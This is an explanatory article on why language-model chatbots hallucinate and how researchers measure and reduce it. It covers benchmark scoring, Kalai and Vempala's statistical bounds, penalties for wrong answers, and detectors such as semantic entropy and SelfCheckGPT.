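# Consistency checks, self-verification and continual testing as remedies for chatbot hallucination

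## What would it mean for a chatbot to check itself against reality?

A chatbot is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned statistical patterns from very large collections of text. Their answers are fluent and often right, but some are false, and the false ones tend to read just like the true ones. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

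Better training can reduce hallucination, and so can checks added to the finished model, such as asking it the same question several times, having it review its own draft or looking up its claims. How much these checks help depends on what happens inside the model when it produces an answer.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. When a user types a question, the program cuts it into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. A mechanism called self-attention then adjusts each vector based on the others, so that the vector for "bank" is different beside "river" than beside "loan". The model uses the adjusted vectors to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation until it picks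 a token that marks the end of the answer.

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that ChatGPT can choose at random among the most likely tokens instead of always picking the most probable one. This gives its prose some of the variety of human writing, and it means that the same question can get different answers. Earlier turns of the conversation are also part of the input, along with any mistakes the chatbot made in them.

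Suppose a user asks what year a village railway station opened, and the chatbot answers 1871. The procedure just described does not include looking up the date. Some year will usually score well after the words "the station opened in", even if the training text never contained the right one, so the same computation can produce either a correct date or an invented one.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

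Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to favour answers that score well. Factual accuracy is one of three aims that Pantsar and Fabry identify for this stage, along with coherent language and the avoidance of harmful output. They argue that a factual mistake is unlike an ordinary software bug because the program is running as its makers intended. They call it "a system designed to work most of the time", and say it will make mistakes on content that fits poorly with the general patterns in the data.

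Once the chatbot is released, its weights normally stay fixed. The chatbot only reads them to answer a question, and changing them takes a separate training run. Developers have good reasons to keep training separate from use. Many users share one set of weights, so a lesson from one conversation, true or false, would reach everybody. New training can also damage what a model already knew, and every change produces a model that nobody has tested yet. Updating a deployed model without such losses is called continual learning, and it remains a research problem. Some chatbots keep notes about their users, but the program can store these as text and add them to the input without changing the weights. So if a user corrects the date of the railway station, the correction may last for the rest of that conversation, but the next user can still get 1871.

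### Hallucination and its rival names

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, such as a voice when nobody is speaking. A text chatbot perceives nothing, so some writers prefer "confabulation", the psychiatric term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive, often after brain damage. This term fits somewhat better, because in both cases a fluent account fills a gap. Some researchers, however, use it only for errors that change when the question is repeated, such as giving a date as 1871 on Monday and 1884 on Tuesday. They do not apply it to a chatbot that gives the same wrong year every time.

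Pantsar and Fabry reject both words, and "bullshitting" as well. They draw on conceptual metaphor theory, set out by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson in 1980, which holds that a metaphor applies the structure of a familiar source domain to a target domain that people want to understand. A metaphor can fail because the two domains are too different. Thinking of snakes as big worms, for example, leaves out that snakes can kill. It can also fail because nobody has found a workable mapping, as with "mathematics is poetry", or because the source is itself obscure, as with "life is hell". Pantsar and Fabry conclude that none of the three mental metaphors improves anyone's understanding of chatbot mistakes. Their concern is partly practical, since users share the job of catching these mistakes and will do it worse if they misunderstand the software.

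That is a fair complaint about what the word suggests, but a weaker reason to give it up, since "hallucination" has stuck and can be defined without reference to perception. The definition above excludes offensive remarks and garbled sentences, which are different kinds of failure, as well as wrong guesses that the chatbot labels as guesses. But "unsupported" includes some statements that happen to be true, such as a detail in a summary that appears nowhere in the document being summarized.

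### Reality testing

In psychiatry, "reality testing" is the ability to distinguish what comes from one's own mind from what comes from outside, and to give up a belief when the evidence goes against it. Someone who hears a voice say their name can look in the next room, ask a companion whether they heard it too, or remember that they were half asleep. De Boer and colleagues (2026) compare chatbot hallucination with this ability in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*

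The comparison is appealing partly because it shifts attention from the source of false content to what happens to it afterwards. People produce a lot of false content in dreams, daydreams and faulty memories, and discard most of it. If a chatbot's raw output will always contain some fabrications, a later check that catches them might matter more than further improving that output.

The mechanisms differ, though. A person's senses supply new evidence all day, unprompted. A language model without tools has only the text in front of it and weights that no longer change. When such a model "checks" a date, it runs the same next-token computation on a longer text, and the faulty pattern that produced the date may well lead the model to accept it. Fixed weights also prevent the model from remembering, as a person can, that it was wrong last week. Psychiatry deals with the impairment of a capacity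 that most people have, and it would take experiments, rather than the analogy, to show whether a language model has any counterpart to that capacity.

### Four kinds of check

In the railway station example, a consistency check would put the same question to the model many times, or in several wordings, and compare the answers. If the answers vary between 1871, 1884 and 1902, the model probably has no reliable date, and the program can withhold the answer or attach a warning. The method needs no outside source, but it can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. If an old guidebook misprinted the date and a dozen websites copied it, the model may answer 1871 on every attempt and pass the check.

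Self-verification works on a single draft. The program instructs the model to check what it has written, perhaps by listing each factual claim and answering a separate question about it, and then to keep, revise or withdraw the claim. This method relies on the model to evaluate its own claims, whereas a consistency check can use a fairly simple comparison of answers.

An external check uses evidence from outside the model, such as search results, a database or the railway company's own timetable. The check is only as good as the source and the model's reading of it.

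In continual evaluation, a developer or an independent tester repeatedly puts questions to the deployed chatbot, over time and across versions, and records how it does. Some testers use a fixed list of questions, while others write new ones or sample from real use. The tester learns whether errors are becoming more or less common, but this doesn't correct the answers users are getting at the time, and somebody then has to act on the results. In the psychiatric comparison, continual evaluation corresponds to the follow-up appointment rather than the patient's own judgement.

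Without outside information, consistency checks and self-verification test whether a model's outputs agree with each other. Agreement is evidence of truth only to the extent that the model's errors vary between answers or the model can detect them on review. External checks don't depend on either condition, and neither does continual evaluation when the tester has reliable answers for comparison.

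### Counting hallucinations

Knowing whether any of these checks works requires counting hallucinations, and the common ways of counting give very different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 20. Declining to answer, or admitting to not knowing, is called abstention.

If a chatbot answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and leaves 20 unanswered, its accuracy over all questions is 60% and its coverage, the share of questions it attempted, is 80%. Its error rate among attempted answers is 25%, because 20 of the 80 were wrong. This is how often a user reading the chatbot's answers will meet a false one.

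AA-Omniscience, a widely cited test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses another denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate excludes the 60 correct answers. Of the other 40 questions, the chatbot answered 20 wrongly, so its rate is 50%. This figure describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, but it is a poor guide to how often a user will meet a falsehood. A more knowledgeable chatbot with 90 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 5 abstentions also has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it gave a quarter as many false answers.

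A chatbot could also get a hallucination rate of 0% by declining every question, but it would be useless. The benchmark therefore also reports a net score, from −100 to 100, which adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention. The chatbot in the example gets 60 − 20 = 40. If it had declined half of the questions it got wrong, its accuracy would still be 60%, but its net score would rise to 50 and its hallucination rate would fall to 25%.

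None of these figures directly measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Abstention depends on a similar but cruder ability, because a model that cannot distinguish its weak answers from its strong ones will decline the wrong questions.

### What AA-Omniscience has found

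*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions drawn from academic and industry sources. They cover 42 topics in subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. The benchmark's net score penalizes wrong answers, because the common practice of crediting right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages guessing.

In the first results, all but three of the models gave wrong answers more often than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, had the highest accuracy, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate (the announcement gives both 28% and 26%). Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

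By early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the same version of the test with a score of 44, according to the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Much of OpenAI's gain came from fewer wrong answers. At the highest effort setting, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, to 51% for Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that accuracy did not suffer. The hallucination rate is a weak measure on its own, however. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the same results page, at 1%, but its net score was nowhere near the top.

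In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which kept the formula for the hallucination rate but changed the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a set of 3,000 questions, half the former number. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy to separate the models, then added new ones and fixed those that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, and the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

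On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest rate, at 4%.

If partial answers count as zero in the net score, these published figures are enough to estimate how many questions each model got right and wrong. For Carbon, correct minus wrong answers is 54 per 100 questions, and wrong answers are 11% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Together, these give about 59 correct and 5 wrong answers. For Fable, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

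| Per 100 questions | Example above | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | about 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 20 | about 5 | about 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 20 | about 37 | about 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 40 | 54 | 46 |

(Rounding makes Carbon's column add up to 101.)

Out of every hundred questions, Fable answers about nine more correctly than Carbon does, but it also gives about seventeen more false answers. Which is preferable depends on how much a false answer harms the person who receives it. Argon is even more cautious than Carbon. It did not make the top three, so its net score was at most 46. That score and its 4% hallucination rate mean that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, nearly all the others.

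In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article on Auton AI News, Voss (2026) has since reported a lower figure for Carbon and attributed it to an update of the benchmark on 7 November. However, the company's own page of 1 November lists Carbon at 11%. The 4.2% could come from a later rerun or from a mix-up with Argon's 4%. It is also close to the share of all questions that Carbon answered wrongly, a little under 5%, but that is a different quantity. 11% is the figure to use until Artificial Analysis itself shows the lower one. Even if 4.2% is correct, it does not mean that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time", as the article claims, because the denominator leaves out every question that the model got right.

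Carbon's lead may not have lasted long. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported later in November that Google had released a successor, Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

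## Why do chatbots still invent facts after post-training?

Developers have spent years refining post-training, but even Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience in November 2026, usually gave a false answer when it lacked the right one. Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology and their co-authors offer a statistical explanation in which pre-training leads a base model to invent certain facts even when its training text contains no errors, and most of the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing.

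### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) starts from a conflict between predicting text and stating facts. One example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor has to treat them as fairly likely. But a program that generates them from scratch will nearly always generate false ones, since no rule determines who ate what. The paper calls such facts arbitrary. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules and apply them to sums it has never seen.

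To estimate how often a base model will run into arbitrary facts that were missing from its training text, researchers use a method that originated with Alan Turing and that I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them were of species she saw only once. The method puts the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species at about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the statements about birthdays in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A base model that imitates its source faithfully will state birthdays for such people at about the same rate, and it has to make up the dates.

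### From judging statements to generating them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same result with an argument that also covers other kinds of error. It compares generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Any language model can be tested on a set of statements in which half are true and come from the source of the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. If there are E plausible falsehoods, a statement counts as "judged valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as "judged invalid" otherwise.

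Mistakes on the test imply false statements in the model's own output. If the model judges a falsehood valid, it generates that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which is more than twice the falsehood's share of the test, 1/(2E). If the model judges many true statements invalid, the source must often produce statements that the model considers improbable. A model that imitates the source will then produce improbable statements about as often. Few of these can be true, because there are far fewer true statements than false ones and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The others are false. Together these two cases give the bound:

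error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements that the model rates above the threshold.

### The birthday example in numbers

Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of new questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday the model has never seen. No method can judge dates for these people better than a coin toss, so the model misjudges about half of the items about them, or 10% of the whole test. Doubling this gives 20%.

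Kalai and colleagues then make two small deductions. The first is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points, because each person has 364 wrong dates and at most two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"). The second allows for chance in the sample of training text. For N statements it is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, or about 1.5 points here. So a perfectly calibrated base model, with δ = 0, will give a false date in at least about 18% of its responses. This minimum could not be much higher, because they also describe a calibrated model whose error rate in this example would be at most about 20%.

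The guarantee weakens with less data. With one million statements, the allowance for chance is nearly 12 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%, while with ten thousand the formula gives no guarantee.

The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. If a few celebrities account for most mentions of birthdays, the rate can be low even when most people in the text appear only once. The rate also applies only to questions distributed like the training text. When asked about people the text never mentioned, a model that guesses will give a wrong date 364 times out of 365.

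### What the bound assumes

Kalai and Vempala assume that the training text is free of errors, that its documents are independent samples from one source, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact. They also assume that the model generates text without a prompt and that no unseen fact is far more probable than the others. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, but it treats each correct answer as a random draw, independent of the others. Real facts are often less arbitrary. A model that has learned when a railway line opened can make a fair guess at when a station on it opened, so the floor on errors would be lower for such facts. Errors in the training text raise the floor, because a base model also copies mistakes from its sources.

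*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original framework counts a statement as true only if the source of the training text could produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were correct.

The bound also leaves some hallucinations unexplained. Chatbots have often invented references to articles and court cases, and a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting some. But most published articles appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to invent their titles. They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model's weights must store much else besides titles. Other errors occur because a model is poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten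 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Calibration is the assumption that matters most for chatbots. Pre-training tends to produce it, because a model that gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold would predict better if those probabilities were rescaled. Training therefore pushes δ towards zero. Post-training optimises for other things and can raise δ again. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

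### Is hallucination inevitable?

A chatbot that can abstain can satisfy the bound without making errors. Suppose that in the birthday example it gives the right date for everyone whose birthday was in the training text and says "I don't know" for everyone else. It makes no errors, and the inequality still holds because the chatbot abstains on 20% of questions, all of which the source would have answered with a date. This makes δ 20 percentage points, which lowers the minimum error rate to zero.

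Adding more "I don't know" responses to the training text wouldn't teach a base model to abstain whenever it lacks a fact, because a calibrated base model learns to abstain as often as the text does. Post-training, or a check added afterwards, has to make the chatbot abstain more often than its source text, specifically when it lacks the fact.

The safer chatbot is "miscalibrated" in the sense used in the bound, meaning that its output has a different distribution from its training text. It can still be calibrated in the sense that good abstention requires, which is that it accurately estimates how likely it is to be right on each question.

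Kalai and Vempala warned in 2023 against taking their result to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can answer very few questions. The practical question is how many useful answers a chatbot would have to give up to come close to never hallucinating.

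Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They treat a language model as a computable function, meaning that a program can calculate its answer to any question. A second function, the "ground truth", gives the one correct answer to each question. They define a model as hallucinating if, however long it is trained, there is always some question on which it differs from the ground truth.

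The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models, at every stage of training, as the rows of a table, and all possible questions as the columns. It then defines a ground truth whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong on at least one question. With a small change to the construction, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. The argument also works for any single model, whatever its design or training data.

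This proves that no program can be right about every computable ground truth. But the proof fixes the models first and then chooses facts to contradict them, and the facts users ask about aren't chosen that way. A lookup table can get every fact right if the facts are fixed first and the list is finite, such as the opening dates of all the railway stations in a country. The theorem also gives no error rate. A model that failed only on questions more than a billion characters long would be wrong infinitely often, but no user would notice. A 2025 reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, makes this distinction in its title.

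The two results also differ on abstention. Xu and colleagues allow only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. It would not count as one if hallucination were defined as a falsehood presented as fact. Kalai and colleagues accept that some questions are beyond any feasible computation, such as decrypting a message without the key, but they count "I don't know" as a valid response to such questions.

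Xu and colleagues showed that no model can answer everything correctly, and Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated base model will invent arbitrary facts at a rate researchers can estimate. Neither result rules out a post-trained chatbot that declines the questions it cannot answer.

### Why guessing pays

Many current chatbots too rarely decline to answer, and Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can never lower a model's score. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it names a date and no chance if it abstains.

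In 2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining.

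Benchmark scores affect a model indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data, methods and versions for release. If a change makes a model answer "I don't know" more often but lowers its accuracy by two points, a developer who follows the leaderboard will drop the change. Reinforcement learning can discourage such answers more directly when it rewards correct answers and treats "I don't know" as a failure.

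OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper, illustrates the problem with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model ranks two points higher by accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers.

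SimpleQA's designers did not intend this ranking. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gives as many correct answers and as few wrong ones as possible, and the test has a separate grade for questions not attempted. Developers still often report accuracy as the main result.

The comparison shows how a score can hide false answers, but it doesn't show that scoring caused them, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess. The survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive exists but doesn't measure how much of today's hallucination it explains.

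### A penalty for wrong answers

The alternative that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1, and score answers as follows: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering pays only if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

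p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

The left side simplifies to p − t, so answering pays only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) If a model has 80% confidence in its answer for the station's opening date, its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

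Applied to the published SimpleQA results, the rule reverses the ranking:

| Per 100 SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older model has 2 more right answers than the newer one but also 49 more wrong ones, so the newer model scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about a twenty-fifth of a point. At a penalty of 1 point, however, both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would beat them both.

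### Rescoring the benchmarks

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that the model can adjust to it, and that the benchmarks developers already compete on should include such penalties. They argue that a few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh hundreds of others that reward guessing.

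The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. A benchmark that hides its penalty for wrong answers favours whichever model happens to have the matching level of caution, whereas stating the penalty lets one model do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. Testers can check whether a model does this by comparing its right and wrong answers as the threshold rises.

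In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the *Nature* version), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such questions "open rubric" and test the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple consistency check. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't.

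With ordinary questions, the check reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the models scored higher with the check than without it. They also did better with a stated penalty of zero, but that result provides little evidence about abstention because Kalai and colleagues had changed the procedure so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

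Stating the rules also led the models to abstain more as the threshold rose, but not by enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the check had negative scores, so they would have done better to decline every question. With the scoring stated in the question, the GPT-5 model became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that its lower accuracy in the earlier comparison had come from declining questions it could have got right.

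Some objections concern usefulness. In an article on IBM Think, the company's news site, Kate Soule, who works on IBM's Granite models, warned that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either. The negative scores partly support her point, because under a heavy penalty an empty program can score higher than four of the best models of their time. A developer would need to look at coverage as well as the score. Soule also expects some hallucination to remain under any scoring, and wants further checks to detect statements that lack evidence.

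Kalai and colleagues concede that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It leaves out partial answers such as "sometime in autumn" and counts a small mistake the same as a dangerous invention.

A harder problem is that the rule depends on how accurately the model estimates its own chances of being right. A model that assigns 95% probability to a wrong date will give that date even at a threshold of 0.9, and will do so every time if the error is stable. Developers can penalize such overconfidence during development and build the penalties into the rewards for reinforcement learning, but the model still needs some internal signal that separates facts it has learned from those it is making up.

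Developers could also penalize "I don't know" less during pre-training. Vempala told IBM Think that this might have undesirable side effects, because researchers don't fully understand why the current training objective works so well.

Scoring has changed a little since the preprint appeared in September 2025. AA-Omniscience, released later that year, calculates its net score using the rule above with t = 0.5. But it is a new test, and the proposal was to change how established tests are scored. In the *Nature* article of April 2026, Kalai and colleagues still described the vast majority of popular evaluations as grading answers simply right or wrong.

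## Can a model tell when it is inventing?

A chatbot can decline the questions it would get wrong only if something identifies them before the user sees the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of error in how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and in the numbers the model computes while it writes.

A program can detect likely errors by turning either signal into a suspicion score for each answer. Researchers usually rate such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks answers, so someone still has to choose the suspicion score above which the program withholds an answer or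 adds a warning.

### Asking the same question again

If a model has learned a fact, the right continuation has a high probability, so it appears in nearly every answer. If it hasn't, the probability is spread over many continuations, so random sampling gives a different answer each time.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) presents a detector based on this idea that needs neither outside sources nor access to the model's internals. The model first answers a request at temperature 0. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, and 0 means none.) It then answers the same request 20 more times at temperature 1. For each sentence of the first answer, a language model reads the 20 other answers one at a time and judges whether each supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score.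 For example, 15 "no" and 5 "yes" judgments give a score of 0.75.

Manakul and his co-authors also tried comparisons that need less computation. One uses a small model built to spot contradictions, and it did almost as well. The simplest counts words and flags a sentence as suspect if it contains a word that rarely appears in the other answers.

The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators read the 1,908 sentences and found something false in 73% of them, so flagging sentences at random would score 73 out of 100 on the measure used here, the area under the precision–recall curve. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93. Detectors based on GPT-3's own token probabilities, which SelfCheckGPT doesn't need, scored between 81 and 88. On the harder task of finding wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely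 invented, SelfCheckGPT scored 53, against 30 for random flagging.

A further experiment replaced the 20 extra answers with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score rose only from 93.4 to 93.6 on the main task, but from 53 to 65 on the harder one. So the extra answers were about as useful as an encyclopedia for detecting when GPT-3 had made up a whole life story. They were less useful for picking out one invented sentence among correct ones, which is the more common problem with the far more accurate chatbots of 2026.

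### Grouping the answers by meaning

Two answers can differ in wording and still agree. If the question is when a station opened, "1871" and "The station opened in 1871" are the same answer, and a measure that treats them as different overstates disagreement. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary.

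The program first samples ten answers at temperature 1. It then takes them one by one and asks a language model whether the new answer and the first member of an existing group imply each other, given the question. If they do, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group it starts its own. Finally, the program calculates the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely something is spread:

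H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is a group's share of the answers, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose that five of ten answers date the railway station to 1871, three to 1884 and two to 1902. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. If all ten answers give 1871, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten different dates give ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible with ten samples. Without the grouping step, ten answers that all gave 1871 in different words would also score 2.30.

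This is the "discrete" version of the method, which only counts answers, so it works on chatbots whose makers don't disclose token probabilities. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

Their tests covered six open models from 2023, in the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and five sets of questions, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions, whereas semantic entropy needs no training examples.

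Grouping can go wrong. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these answers in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may mention different things. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. The entropy separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

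Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in the narrow sense, for errors that vary, and state that their method doesn't help with errors a model makes consistently. They also argue that confabulations must have made up a large part of all errors in the models they tested, because semantic entropy, which can detect only confabulations, beat the trained classifier, which could in principle detect every kind of error.

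### Later tests of semantic entropy

Semantic entropy has held up unevenly in later tests by other researchers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues tested it on two newer Llama models from Meta in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). On short trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.91 with the smaller model and 0.81 with the larger. An adapted version reached about 0.72 and 0.71 on long answers full of names and dates, but only 0.65 and 0.60 on long answers to medical questions.

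On the trivia questions, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a simpler measure that needs no repeated sampling, did slightly better, reaching 0.94 and 0.84. This doesn't contradict the 2024 result, because the entropy was calculated only over the few tokens that named the answer, where there is little room for paraphrase. It suggests that the extra computation for grouping answers is worthwhile mainly when they are full sentences.

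*SelfCheck-Eval* refines the word-counting version of SelfCheckGPT by adding together the counts of words with nearly the same meaning, so that "harbour" no longer looks suspicious just because the other answers used "port". *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also targets confabulation in the narrow sense, so it has the same restriction that Farquhar and colleagues described.

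Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, warn that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy of answers the model has learned well, while too little can hide real inconsistency. They recommend asking about one fact at a time, because a question that covers several facts mixes the uncertainty about each.

### Asking the model about its own answer

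Sampling treats the model as a black box. A more direct approach is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022).

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes a test in which a model answered a question, then was shown the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model gave to "true", which the paper calls P(True), served as its confidence. On tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and programming, the largest model tended to give higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones. The values were well calibrated when the prompt contained some worked examples and less so without them. Models also tended to overrate their own answers, but they did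 better after seeing several of their other attempts at the same question, which in effect gave them some of the evidence that a consistency check uses.

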